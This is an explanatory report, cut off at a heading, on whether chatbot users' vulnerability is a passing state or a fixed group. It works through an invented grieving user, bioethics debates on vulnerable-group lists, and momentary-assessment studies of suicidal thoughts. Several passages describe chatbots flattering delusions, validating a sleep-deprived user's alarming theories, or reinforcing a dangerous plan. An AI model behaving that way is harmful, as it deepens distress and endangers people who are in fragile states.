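# Vulnerability as a passing state of chatbot users, not a fixed group

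## What does it mean to call vulnerability a state instead of a group?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes users who turn to it for life advice, coaching and support. Some of these conversations go badly. A chatbot may agree with a delusion, become someone's only confidant, or, deep into a long exchange, give a suicidal person an answer it should have withheld. Companies, regulators and researchers tend to call the people most exposed to such harm "vulnerable users". The phrase leaves open whether vulnerability is a fact about a person, like age or a medical diagnosis, or about a person at a particular time, like exhaustion.

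A *vulnerable group* is a set of people whom others consider at higher risk because of a lasting characteristic such as age, diagnosis or disability. On this view, vulnerable users are a minority, and someone who knew enough about each user could list them. The American Psychological Association took this approach in a warning about chatbots quoted by Gizmodo. Its "vulnerable groups" are children and teenagers, who lack the experience to judge risks, and people with mental health problems who are eager for support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar distinction when he wrote, as PC Gamer reported, that most users can keep reality and fiction apart "but a small percentage cannot".

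If vulnerability is a state, most people pass through it at some time, and any list of vulnerable people would need rewriting every day. A *vulnerable state* is a period of hours to months in which a person is easier to harm or influence than is usual for that person. A vulnerable group is made up of people who are easier to harm or influence than other people, so a person can meet one definition but not the other. A man with a history of psychosis may be having an ordinary week by his own standards and still be at more risk from a chatbot that flatters his theories than his neighbour is on the worst night of her year.

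The view that vulnerability is a state is older than today's chatbots. Moral philosophers and people who work on consumer protection both reached versions of it. In *Literature Review on Consumer Vulnerability*, written for the statutory body Consumer Scotland, Hirst (2023) traced a shift away from classes of disadvantaged consumers towards the view that anyone can move in and out of vulnerability. She added that a person can be vulnerable in one kind of transaction and not in another. Some of the critics she covered worry that treating vulnerability as universal makes it harder to see the serious disadvantage that particular groups face.

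In everyday talk, people mix the idea of vulnerability as a state with the idea of vulnerable people as a group. When Elon Musk attacked ChatGPT's safety record, Sam Altman replied that some of its users "may be in very fragile mental states" and, in the same exchange, spoke of the need to "protect vulnerable users", according to Futurism's *Going on the Record*. A fragile mental state may pass within days, but "vulnerable users" sounds like a category of customer.

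### One user over a year

Carol, an invented user, is forty-six and keeps the books for a building firm. She has no diagnosis, disability or history of mental illness. Suppose every safeguard OpenAI had announced for ChatGPT by May 2026 is in force throughout the year this example covers.

In January, Carol asks for spreadsheet formulas and for polite letters to customers who pay late. Nobody would call her vulnerable. If vulnerability means belonging to a group, that judgment is about Carol herself and should hold next month too, but if it is a state, the judgment covers only January. The protections around her are universal defaults, meaning safeguards that apply to every user in every conversation. For example, OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions. Carol never notices these defaults. A group rule, meaning a safeguard that depends on membership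 in a category, could affect her only by mistake. OpenAI told Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, that it was building a system to predict whether a user is over or under 18, and that users whose age it could not confirm with confidence would get the under-18 version. If the system put Carol in that version by mistake, she would have to prove her age to leave it.

Carol's brother dies in March. She asks ChatGPT to help with the eulogy, then comes back in the evenings to talk about him. If vulnerability is a state, Carol's has changed. As Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) write in *Situating Vulnerability*, a person who is not vulnerable in January may be in March. If vulnerability means belonging to a group, whether she counts as vulnerable depends on who drew up the list of groups. She is in neither of the American Psychological Association's two groups, because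 she is not a minor and ordinary grief is not a diagnosis. A longer list could include the bereaved, but bereavement is an event rather than a lasting characteristic, so adding it is already a step towards treating vulnerability as a state.

Her protections in March are probably the same as in January. A state-triggered safeguard switches on only when a conversation shows visible signs of a vulnerable state, and switches off afterwards. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) quotes the company's example of a trigger, "signs of acute distress". A woman who writes sadly and sensibly about her brother may not show any such signs.

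Carol's sleep gets worse in April. She sleeps three or four hours a night, and some nights not at all, and she often talks to ChatGPT between one and four in the morning. She pastes in her brother's last text messages and asks whether he was trying to warn her. The chatbot offers possibilities, she picks the most alarming, and the next night's conversation starts from there. After two nights without sleep, she types that she has worked it all out and has never felt so clear.

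On the group view, the bookkeeper is classified just as she was in January. She would be counted as vulnerable only if she saw a doctor, received a diagnosis and somehow let the company know. On the state view, she is now at her most vulnerable. In August 2025 OpenAI illustrated a gap in its safeguards with a similar case, a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and proposes to drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might fail to recognise the danger and might reinforce the idea by being curious about it. It planned an update that would have the model explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. The example does not depend on the user's age or medical history.

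Carol would get only patchy protection in April. ChatGPT may suggest a break after a very long session, whatever the session is about. If she mentions suicide, it should point her to a crisis line. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced "safety summaries", short notes that carry a warning sign from one conversation into the next. OpenAI built them for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and Carol's theory about the text messages is none of these, though such notes seem well suited to a story that grows night by night.

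Another protection depends on what Carol did while she was well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets any adult name a friend or relative as a contact. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case, which OpenAI tries to finish within an hour, and the contact may get a brief message that includes none of the chat. This works only if the contact has already accepted an invitation, which they must do within a week of receiving it. Carol would have had to set this up in, say, January, when she had no reason to think she might need it.

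By October she is sleeping again, seeing her friends, and using ChatGPT for spreadsheets. If vulnerability is a state, the episode is over and any special treatment that began in April should have ended. If vulnerability is membership in a group, either she was never on the list and was treated the same all year, or a diagnosis from April is still on file and she counts as a vulnerable user even when she asks about value-added tax.

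Treating vulnerability as a state fits Carol's year, but treating it as group membership would fit some other users better. If she had been fifteen, a rule protecting minors would have covered her all year without anybody having to interpret what she typed. Even Xu and colleagues, who argue against lists as the sole trigger of protection, keep age as a reason for extra care, because the main risk to minors often never shows in the dialogue. A group rule needs only one fact about the user, while a state-triggered safeguard has to examine everybody's conversations for signs of trouble and fails whenever the person in trouble writes nothing unusual.

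### How long a passing state lasts

"Passing" can mean very different lengths of time. Some vulnerable states last for hours. Carol may be vulnerable at three in the morning but not at ten, after coffee and a call from her sister. Acute stress after an accident or a threat of dismissal may last for days or weeks, and grief commonly lasts for months. Business Companion, a British guide to consumer law for firms, lists difficult periods such as bereavement, divorce and ill health as causes of vulnerability. Deakin University's *A different view of consumer vulnerability* counts both grief and stress as short-term states. Hamilton, Dunnett and Piacentini's *Introduction* to the study of consumer vulnerability connects it with times of transition, including job loss, natural disaster, becoming a parent and ageing, though ageing does not pass.

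Short states also occur within longer ones. Carol's bad nights fall within a bad month, which falls within a longer period of mourning. Whether she is in a vulnerable state at noon on a Tuesday in April depends on the period considered, because she may be fine for that hour even though she is vulnerable that month.

How long a state lasts determines what a safeguard needs. A chatbot can respond to a state of a few hours using only the current conversation. To respond to a state of several months, it needs some memory of earlier conversations or a setting that the user has switched on. The longer a state lasts, the harder it is to distinguish from membership in a group. Hirst described a spectrum from "transitory" to "persistent", and a depression in its third year is, for most practical purposes, like a lasting characteristic. The definition above stops at months, but that limit is a convention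 and someone could reasonably set it elsewhere.

### How the two pictures combine

Hirst also wrote that vulnerability can be sporadic. It may keep returning to the same person because of *standing susceptibility*, a lasting tendency to enter vulnerable states more often, more easily or more deeply than other people. Suppose Carol's sister Anne has had two episodes of depression, and both women are now grieving the same death. Anne stops sleeping within days, Carol after a month, so Anne enters the state more easily. She may also go deeper into it, or become vulnerable again the next winter after a much smaller setback. Both sisters pass through a vulnerable state, but it would still have been useful to know beforehand which of them was more likely to.

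The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, uses both ideas in its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021). It treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk that includes every customer, and it lists characteristics that raise the risk, such as poor health, low resilience to shocks and poor literacy. The list also includes new caring responsibilities, so the FCA does not separate the lasting from the passing as strictly as this report's terms do. Altman also combined the two ideas when he said, in remarks reported by PC Gamer, that he did not want ChatGPT to reinforce the beliefs of a user who is "in a mentally fragile state and prone to delusion". The fragile state may pass, but being prone to delusion sounds like a standing susceptibility.

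The group and state views can both be described by the share of weeks in a year that each user spends in a vulnerable state. On the strictest group view, that share is close to one for a few people and zero for everybody else, while on the strictest state view it is the same small number for all users. Neither extreme is plausible, and the disagreement is about how unequal the shares are.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 have a standing susceptibility and spend five weeks of the year in a vulnerable state, while the other 900 spend one week each. The susceptible users are five times as likely as the others to be vulnerable in a given week, but the others, who would not be on any list of vulnerable people, account for 900 of the 1,400 vulnerable weeks, or nearly two thirds. If the susceptible users were vulnerable for twenty weeks instead of five, they would account for about 69%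 of the total. Known groups can therefore be at higher risk even when most vulnerable moments occur among ordinary users. Whether both are true of chatbot users depends on how many are susceptible and how much time each group spends vulnerable.

### What turns on the choice

Whether vulnerability is a group or a state changes what a percentage means. Suppose a company reports that 1% of its users show signs of serious distress in a given week. If vulnerability is a fixed group, these are the same people every week, and the yearly share is still 1%. If it is a state that affects entirely different people each week, the yearly share could reach 52%. The weekly figure is the same in both cases. It also can't be compared directly with a yearly figure, such as the National Alliance on Mental Illness estimate, which Platformer cites, that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness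 each year.

A company also has to decide whether to sort its users, and by what criteria. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable to "many users who had no mental health problems". In the same post, which appears in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, he promised to relax the restrictions in most cases. If the people without problems are a stable majority, a company can identify them once and relax the rules for them. Carol was one of them in January, so a company that sorted her then and never checked again would still have given her the relaxed version in April.

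Universal safeguards would cover Carol in April without anyone having to notice her, but every user would have to put up with their drawbacks all year. Group rules leave her out, and they restrict people in the listed groups even on days when nothing is wrong. State-triggered safeguards are meant to apply only in the weeks when a user is vulnerable, but they depend entirely on detecting that state.

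Each kind of safeguard also needs an end date. A rule for minors ends at the eighteenth birthday, but somebody has to choose when a safeguard tied to a state ends. When OpenAI announced its safety summaries, it gave no figure. It said only that it keeps them "for a limited time" and that mental health experts advised on how long earlier context should count. A note that expires after a day would suit a single bad night, but it would be weeks too short for Carol's April. A note that lasted until she had finished grieving would still be there in the summer, on days when she only wanted a formula from ChatGPT.

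## Why did ethicists turn against lists of vulnerable groups?

Medical researchers had to decide whom to protect decades before chatbot companies did, and they started with a list. In 1979 a US national commission published the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human beings. The commission asked researchers to take special care with racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people living in institutions. Earlier codes had relied mainly on informed consent, meaning that people agree to take part after hearing what a study involves. The commission kept that requirement for everybody and added protection for the groups it named.

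Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, trace a long confusion back to this combination. If everybody in a study needs protection, everybody is vulnerable to something, and the commission left it unclear how that ordinary vulnerability relates to the special vulnerability of the listed groups. It also had at least three reasons for listing a group: members might be unable to consent, easy to pressure or exploit, or more likely to come to harm. One of these reasons can apply to a person without the others. A clearer consent form would not help a healthy prisoner who understands it but fears what will happen if he refuses to sign, or a surgeon with advanced cancer who is free to refuse but still in physical danger.

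### Too broad and too narrow

In 2004, Carol Levine and five co-authors criticized this way of protecting people in *The Limitations of "Vulnerability" as a Protection for Human Research Participants*. They argued that the label "vulnerable" was both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad because it stereotyped whole categories of people, including members who needed no special protection, and because it covered so many categories that almost anyone qualified. *Vulnerability to influence*, a reply that accepts both criticisms, compares the label to "status crimes" such as vagrancy. In both cases, outsiders impose a fixed label and treat it as part of the person.

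The label was too narrow because it directed attention to the people in a study and away from the study itself. Rogers and colleagues summarise the argument that better consent procedures do nothing about a dangerous protocol, a researcher with a conflict of interest or a badly run institution. For example, a healthy 35-year-old engineer might volunteer for a drug trial run by a doctor who owns shares in the manufacturer. The engineer belongs to none of the groups in the Belmont Report, and adding more groups would not help, because the danger comes from the doctor's shares. Xu and colleagues, who apply the argument to chatbots, describe the label's two faults as false positives and false negatives.

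Lists could also hurt the people on them. When a review board doubts that members of a group can consent, the simplest way to protect them is to keep them out of the study. Rogers and colleagues give children, pregnant women, old people and people with mental illnesses as examples of groups harmed by this exclusion, because doctors then know less about which treatments work for them. According to *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research*, a label of vulnerability is also hard to remove, so it can make matters worse for a population that already suffers from stigma.

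Levine still supported some group rules. In *Group questions value of vulnerability designation*, a news item about the article, she defended protections for children and asked for clearer rules on research with people who are mentally ill or have diminished mental capacity. But she objected to review boards that only check the list. She wanted them to also ask how individual people might be vulnerable and which features of a given protocol might make them more so.

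### Layers instead of labels

Some critics concluded that the concept of vulnerability was useless. In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability: Layers Not Labels* (2009), the Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna argued that it was worth keeping, provided people stopped using it to label parts of the population. A person can have several layers of vulnerability at once, and each needs separate attention.

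*Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells one of Luna's examples. A woman is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but she becomes vulnerable if she lives in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights. If she is also poor and illiterate, she has further layers of vulnerability and is worse off than a rich, educated woman under the same law. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* quotes Luna as writing that layers "may be acquired, as well as removed, one by one". To extend her example, if the woman learns to read, she loses one layer but is still poor and subject to the law. If parliament repeals the law, every woman in the country loses that layer at once, but poor women still have the layer that comes from poverty.

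Describing vulnerability in layers, rather than as a label that a person either has or lacks, identifies separate problems that may have separate remedies. Luna made a similar case about old people in middle-income Latin American countries in *‘Vulnerability’, an Interesting Concept for Public Health* (2014), distinguishing several vulnerabilities that a label for the whole age group would treat as one.

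Five years later, in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (2019), Luna described layers as dispositions, which are tendencies that show only under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands on the shelf, but it breaks only when it falls. Luna calls the condition that activates a layer its stimulus condition, and *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* calls it a "trigger". Luna also introduced "cascade" vulnerability, in which one layer sets off or worsens others. In her procedure, an ethics committee first identifies the layers and then ranks them. A layer that sets off others is a good candidate for the top of the ranking, since dealing with it may prevent several harms.

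Carol, the bookkeeper whose brother died in March, has a sister, Anne, with a history of depression. In Luna's account, that history is a layer of vulnerability that has no effect in an ordinary week. The death triggers it, Anne stops sleeping, and the lack of sleep weakens her judgment and leads her to withdraw from friends who might have noticed. The account covers both Anne's lasting susceptibility and the vulnerable state that follows the trigger. It also covers outside circumstances. A chatbot that answers at three in the morning and agrees with Carol's most alarming theory is part of what makes her vulnerable, just as the restrictive law is in Luna's example.

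*Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* applied the idea of layers in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam. The researchers wanted to recruit the people whom the pandemic had made most vulnerable but did not know who they were. When they asked local informants to map vulnerabilities, they often got a list of groups, and they came to worry that such a list would miss people. They also found that some layers lay dormant until an event activated them. The interviews are good evidence that layers describe people's lives better than group names do, but a qualitative study like this is not designed for the harder test of whether layers predict who will come to harm.

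### Inherent, situational and pathogenic vulnerability

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds instead sorted vulnerability by its source. *Inherent vulnerability* comes from being human. People's bodies fail, they need food and company, and they depend on one another. Everyone has this vulnerability, but its extent varies with age, health, disability and the support available. *Situational vulnerability* comes from a person's circumstances, which may be personal, social, political, economic or environmental. Their example is a family that has to leave a flooded house. The family may be vulnerable for a few weeks in a rich country with insurance and government help, but more or less permanently in a poor country without that help.

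*Pathogenic vulnerability* has two main sources. One is a relationship or a political order that has gone badly wrong, as when a carer sexually abuses a disabled person who depends on him. The other is a response meant to help that instead makes people more vulnerable.

Rogers and colleagues illustrate the harmful response with an Australian case. In 2007 an inquiry in the Northern Territory reported on the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities. It linked the abuse to poverty, distance from police and health services, and a history of dispossession, and stressed that local people should be involved in the response. The federal government instead declared an emergency. It increased the police presence, restricted alcohol and pornography, limited how Aboriginal families could spend their welfare payments, and suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act. Some communities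 welcomed some of the measures. But Rogers and colleagues conclude that the intervention left Aboriginal people more exposed than other Australians to legal penalties and to official intrusion in their homes, often with little evidence that it protected children well enough to justify this.

Their other, less dramatic case is a national disability insurance scheme proposed by Australia's Productivity Commission. They liked most of the proposal, but it told assessors deciding how much support a disabled person needed to take account of what relatives could "reasonably and willingly" provide. The disabled person may go without that support if a relative is unable or unwilling to give it. A relative who does give it takes on unpaid work that the commission itself had linked to depression, ill health and financial strain.

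Similarly, a measure to protect one vulnerable group of chatbot users made others vulnerable. DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, describe how Italy's data protection authority acted in February 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot, because of the danger to minors. Its maker, Luka, ended erotic conversation for all users, apparently in response. Some adults had formed romantic attachments to their chatbots, and the reaction was so strong that the company posted information about suicide prevention.

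Safeguards can themselves make people more vulnerable, a problem called pathogenic vulnerability. This is a reason to be cautious about any safeguard, including one that responds to a user's passing state. A chatbot that responds coldly whenever a user sounds desperate could do the same kind of damage as a badly designed rule for a group.

The three sources of vulnerability overlap. In their 2012 article, Rogers and colleagues list health among the factors that affect inherent vulnerability. Yet in the Edinburgh Law School podcast *Vulnerability Part 1 with Wendy Rogers* (2021), Rogers illustrates situational vulnerability with a person in poor health who catches influenza, and describes pathogenic vulnerability as a subdivision of the situational kind. Luna thinks taxonomies are of little use in practice, and *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* warns that a committee might treat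 one as a checklist. The disagreement is mostly about method. A committee could use the three sources as prompts while looking for layers, which would be compatible with Luna's account.

### Universal, contextual and temporary are different claims

Martha Albertson Fineman, an American legal theorist, makes the broadest claim, that vulnerability is a condition of every human life. In *“Elderly” as Vulnerable*, Fineman (2012) discusses a group that appears on many lists, but argues that bodily life leaves all of us "constantly susceptible" to destruction from outside and decay from within. She criticizes the idea, behind much legal thinking, that a person is an independent individual who looks after himself. Emory University's *Concepts for The Vulnerability and the Human Condition Initiative*, which sets out her theory, describes vulnerability as constant "from birth until death".

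Writers on technology tend to merge different claims about vulnerability. DiPaola and Calo, for instance, say in a single sentence that everyone is vulnerable sometimes and that vulnerability is relational, contingent and a matter of degree. That sentence combines at least three claims: that vulnerability is universal, that it depends on relations and context, and that it is temporary. The view that chatbot users pass in and out of vulnerability requires the third claim, which does not follow from the first two.

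Whether a vulnerability is universal has no bearing on how long it lasts. Everyone is mortal for life, while the helplessness of infancy, which everyone also goes through, is temporary. The risk of complications in childbirth is temporary too, but many people never face it.

Saying that vulnerability depends on relationships also doesn't settle how long it lasts. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher whose work Rogers and colleagues discuss, holds that people are always vulnerable to particular others with respect to particular threats. A child is vulnerable to her parents in this sense for many years, and someone with a severe disability may be vulnerable to a carer for life. Vulnerability that comes from a person's circumstances can last just as long. A change in the economy or the law could in principle end poverty, but many people are poor all their lives.

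Schroeder and Gefenas (2009), in *Vulnerability*, define the term more narrowly than the others do. Under their definition, people are vulnerable if they face a significant probability of an identifiable harm and substantially lack the ability or the means to protect themselves. The table compares the four positions.

| Position | Is everyone vulnerable? | Does it depend on relations or context? | Is it temporary? |
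|---|---|---|---|
| Fineman | Yes, throughout life | Yes, since people live within relationships and institutions | No |
| Luna | Her argument does not require it | Yes | It can be, since layers can come off |
| Rogers and colleagues | Yes, but unequally | Yes, especially situational vulnerability | Situational vulnerability may be brief, intermittent or lasting |
| Schroeder and Gefenas | Everyone is fragile, but only some people are vulnerable | Yes, it depends on the harm and on the means of protection | Their definition leaves this open |

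Fineman holds that everybody is vulnerable from birth until death, so nobody enters or leaves that condition. This is compatible with treating vulnerability as a passing state only because the two views use the word differently. Fineman means only that a person can be harmed, and people can still be easier to harm at some times than at others. Rogers and colleagues have terms for this difference. They say that all human beings are *dispositionally* vulnerable to hunger, because anyone would starve without food, but that most people in rich countries are not *occurrently* vulnerable to it, because they have enough to eat.

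Luna, like Rogers and colleagues, gives good reasons to think that vulnerability can be temporary, and that a fixed label will misdescribe people when it is. None of these authors claims that it usually is. Their work is conceptual, so it cannot show how many chatbot users are temporarily vulnerable, or for how long.

### Does a concept that covers everyone guide anyone?

The word "vulnerable" may no longer help anyone decide whom to protect first if it applies to everyone. Forster, Emanuel and Grady made this complaint in 2001 about a new version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for medical research. They wrote that "if everyone is vulnerable, no one is entitled to special protection" (quoted in Schroeder and Gefenas).

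The ethicists were criticizing a list of groups that had grown to include nearly everybody. In 2008 Samia Hurst, a doctor and bioethicist, collected the groups that international guidelines called vulnerable. They included racial minorities, children, prisoners, pregnant women, the unemployed, nomads, the very sick and healthy volunteers. A list that includes both the very sick and healthy volunteers leaves out few people. The objection that universal theories cover everyone therefore gives lists no advantage over them.

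Schroeder and Gefenas set out to answer the complaint that the concept of vulnerability is too vague and too broad, which their subtitle puts as a question, although Xu and colleagues cite them as critics who make that complaint. They begin by observing that exposure to harm comes in degrees. They cite World Health Organization figures on homicide among people aged 10 to 29, which show 0.8 deaths per 100,000 in Germany and 15.3 in Mexico. Young people in both countries can be murdered, but the rate in Mexico is about nineteen times as high.

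Under this definition, people are vulnerable only if they are exposed to a harm and cannot protect themselves from it. People who stay in Cologne are not vulnerable to malaria because the disease is not present there. Where it is present, a well-informed traveller who can pay for prevention can protect herself, while a villager who cannot afford a net is unprotected. Governments can therefore reduce vulnerability by getting rid of the parasite or by handing out nets.

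This supports the usual reply to the objection, made by Rogers and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, that everyone is vulnerable but some people are more vulnerable than others. The reply is logically sound. Everyone has a body temperature, and measuring it is still useful. But temperature has a scale, and doctors roughly agree on what counts as a fever. Schroeder and Gefenas admit that it is hard to say when ordinary human fragility becomes pronounced enough to justify special protection, and their definition marks that threshold only with the word "significant". Guidelines have not agreed on a threshold since. *Vulnerability in research ethics*, a systematic review of policy documents, concludes that a single comprehensive definition seems out of reach.

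Rogers and colleagues make a related criticism of Fineman and other philosophers who treat vulnerability as part of the human condition. They agree that vulnerability is universal, but ask why it creates obligations, which obligations it creates, and why people owe more to those who are unusually vulnerable. Fineman has a partial defence, because her main concern is what a just state should provide for everyone. Treating everyone as vulnerable supports universal defaults for chatbots, but it doesn't help a company choose which conversations its staff should review.

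### What happens to structural disadvantage

Groups can share a disadvantage that is hard to see when a committee looks at people one at a time. Schroeder and Gefenas show this with two imaginary studies, which they use to test whether groups can be vulnerable at all. In one, healthy volunteers in Britain take part in an early trial of an AIDS vaccine. In the other, sex workers in Kenya let researchers use blood samples that doctors had already taken to monitor their health. Schroeder and Gefenas check for four signs of possible harm: a poor balance of risks and benefits, a breach of privacy, invalid consent, and lack of access to whatever the research produces. They assume that privacy is not breached.

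Each group faces two of the remaining signs of harm. The British volunteers risk their health for little benefit and may not fully understand the trial. The Kenyan women may wrongly believe that giving blood samples will improve their health, and they are unlikely to get a future vaccine. If the studies are swapped, the British volunteers face one sign, invalid consent, and the Kenyan women face three.

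Much of this supports the critics of lists, since the same people became more or less vulnerable when only the study changed. But whichever study they joined, the Kenyan women were likely to miss out on the benefits, and the British volunteers, who have a National Health Service, were not. That is a matter of justice between groups, which people can notice only by comparing the groups. *The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics* explains that protection from unfair burdens has long been one of the reasons for special rules, alongside worries about consent.

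The wrong group label can also hide disadvantage. Schroeder and Gefenas point out that "unemployed" covers both people in Sweden, who can rely on a welfare state, and people in Zimbabwe, who may join an exploitative study for a meal or a health check. They also quote the bioethicist David Resnik, who objects to giving a white businessman in South Africa the same protections as a black woman in an Ethiopian village on the grounds that both live in developing countries.

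Luna can accommodate much of this worry, and so can Rogers and colleagues. Poverty and discrimination can both be layers of vulnerability. The Australian case depends on the history of a particular people, and Rogers and colleagues could hardly have described it without naming them. Someone can reject group membership as proof that a person is vulnerable and still track how groups fare.

A disaster shows why both kinds of information are needed. *Familiar ethical issues amplified*, based on interviews with members of research ethics committees, points out that almost everybody in a stricken area is likely to be more vulnerable than before, but that people whose position was already precarious may be "doubly" vulnerable. Much of the difference in vulnerability between neighbours therefore comes from disadvantage that existed before the disaster.

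The idea of a vulnerable state covers only changes in a person's condition. A company that looked only for changes in each user's usual behaviour might notice Carol in April, but it could easily miss another user who has slept badly and had nobody to talk to for ten years.

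## How much do people change at night, in grief and under stress?

The ethicists argued that vulnerability can come and go, but they had no figures for how much one person changes from one hour or month to the next. Psychologists have measured this for several states, though mostly in people who were already ill. Their main tool is *ecological momentary assessment*, in which people answer a few short questions on their phones several times a day during their daily lives. Ordinary questionnaires about the past month rely on memory, and *Don't Miss the Moment* (2022), a review of 45 articles that used momentary assessment in suicide research, points out that depression biases memory. Momentary questions cover only the present, but people have to answer them dozens of times, so researchers sometimes measure a feeling such as hopelessness with a single word.

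### Differences between people and changes within them

Suppose Carol, the bookkeeper, and her sister Anne rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 four times in a week. Carol answers 1, 3, 1 and 3, and Anne answers 5, 7, 5 and 7. Anne is always lonelier than Carol, so we could reasonably call her the lonely sister. In another week Carol answers 1, 5, 1 and 5, and Anne answers 3, 7, 3 and 7. The eight numbers are the same, but Carol at her loneliest is now lonelier than Anne at her least lonely, so anyone who wanted to help would need to know when to call as well as which sister to call.

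Statisticians describe the difference by splitting the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, into differences between the sisters and changes within each sister. In both weeks the eight answers have a mean of 4 and a variance of 5. In the first week the sisters' own averages are 2 and 6, each 2 points from the overall mean, so differences between the sisters account for 4 of the 5. Each answer lies 1 point from that sister's own average, so changes within each sister account for the remaining 1. In the second week the averages are 3 and 5, so differences between the sisters account for only 1 and changes within each sister account for 4.

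*Within-person variation* therefore makes up 20% of the total in the first week and 80% in the second. Researchers usually report the other part, the between-person share, under the name intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{within-person share} = 1 - \text{ICC} = \frac{\text{within-person variance}}{\text{within-person variance} + \text{between-person variance}}$$

The within-person share of variation in vulnerability would be close to zero if vulnerability depended only on group membership, and close to one, at least over a long enough period, if it were purely a passing state that affected everyone equally.

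The within-person share is easy to misread. If Carol taps 5 when she means 4, the error counts as a change within Carol, so crude questions make people look more changeable than they are. The share also rises when participants resemble one another, because the differences between them are smaller, even if no one changes more.

### Suicidal thoughts from hour to hour

The best-known measurements of this kind concern suicidal thoughts. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (2017), Kleiman, Turner and colleagues followed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. For 28 days, a phone app prompted them four times a day, at random intervals of four to eight hours, to rate from 0 to 4 how much they wanted to die by suicide, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist the urge. In a second study, 36 psychiatric inpatients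 in Boston, whose average stay was about ten days, answered the same questions on a longer scale.

In *Predicting suicidal ideation by interpersonal variables, hopelessness and depression in real-time*, Hallensleben, Glaesmer and colleagues (2018) asked 74 inpatients in Germany with depression about suicidal thoughts ten times a day for six days. They asked separately about passive thoughts, such as feeling that life is not worth living, and active thoughts of suicide. The table gives the within-person share of the variation in each sample.

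| Measure | 54 people with a recent attempt | 36 Boston inpatients | 74 German inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 47% | 33% | about 25% for passive thoughts, 36–47% for active ones |
| Hopelessness | 43% | 34% | about 25% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 39% | 36–47% (loneliness and not belonging) |
| Feeling like a burden | 42% | not asked | 36–47% |
| Ability to resist the urge | 49% | 57% | not asked |

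These people changed a great deal within days. Hopelessness and the sense of being a burden, which psychologists had long treated as fairly stable, changed within hours. The last row may be the closest to vulnerability in the everyday sense. Among the Boston inpatients, the ability to resist the suicidal urge changed more than the desire or the intention did. A patient could want to die about as much at six in the evening as at noon but be much less able to resist.

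Kleiman and colleagues also counted how often an answer differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a person's answers typically lie from her own average. In the first study, 29% of answers differed by that much, and 94% of participants had at least one such jump. If every answer were an independent draw from a bell curve, the share would be about 48%. The lower figure suggests that a bad state often lasted from one prompt to the next, although long runs of zeros would also reduce it.

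Most of the variation in the table still comes from differences between people. In the German sample, about three quarters of the variation in passive suicidal thoughts and hopelessness came from some patients being worse off than others throughout. Even in the first American study, where people changed most, differences between people accounted for 53% of the variation in suicidal thoughts. On these figures, someone who knew only a patient's average answers could predict her responses better than chance, but would often be wrong about a particular afternoon.

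The between-person share doesn't measure lasting susceptibility directly, because the studies were short. Kleiman and Nock, in *Real-time assessment of suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, give the example of a person who reports high stress at every prompt for 14 days. She may always be stressed, or the researchers may have studied her during an unusually stressful two weeks. None of the studies they reviewed ran for more than four weeks, so a vulnerable state that lasts for months counts as a difference between people.

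People also differ in how much they change. In the first American study, people whose suicidal thoughts were more severe on average also had wider swings in severity. *Don't Miss the Moment* describes a later analysis that sorted people who had recently attempted suicide into five patterns, including severe thoughts that hardly varied and mild thoughts that hardly varied. The same five patterns appeared among inpatients. A label such as "high risk" would group a person whose thoughts are always severe with one who is fine on most days and in danger on a few, though only the second moves in and out of a vulnerable state.

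We can learn little about ordinary chatbot users from these results, because the researchers chose people at high risk. Kleiman and colleagues advertised on Reddit forums about self-harm and related problems, and 854 people filled in the screening form. They turned away 744 for not having attempted suicide in the past year. Most adults would report no desire or intention to die by suicide at nearly every prompt, so the split between stable and changing parts could be quite different for them. The loneliness results might apply better to ordinary users, since most people feel lonely sometimes, but the figures above still come from people who were ill or had recently been in crisis.

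Participants in both American studies also missed more than a third of the prompts. If they ignored the phone when they felt worst, the researchers did not record some of the peaks. The German patients answered about 90% of their prompts, but their last prompt of the day came before 8 p.m.

How somebody felt at one moment was a poor guide to how she would feel next. In the American studies, hopelessness and loneliness rose and fell with suicidal thoughts. But once the researchers accounted for how suicidal a person already was, neither feeling predicted her suicidal thoughts four to eight hours later. They warned that their samples were too small to detect a weak effect. Hallensleben and colleagues, who questioned participants at shorter intervals, found that hopelessness and feeling like a burden predicted suicidal thoughts the next time they asked, though the effects were small.

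### Awake at three in the morning

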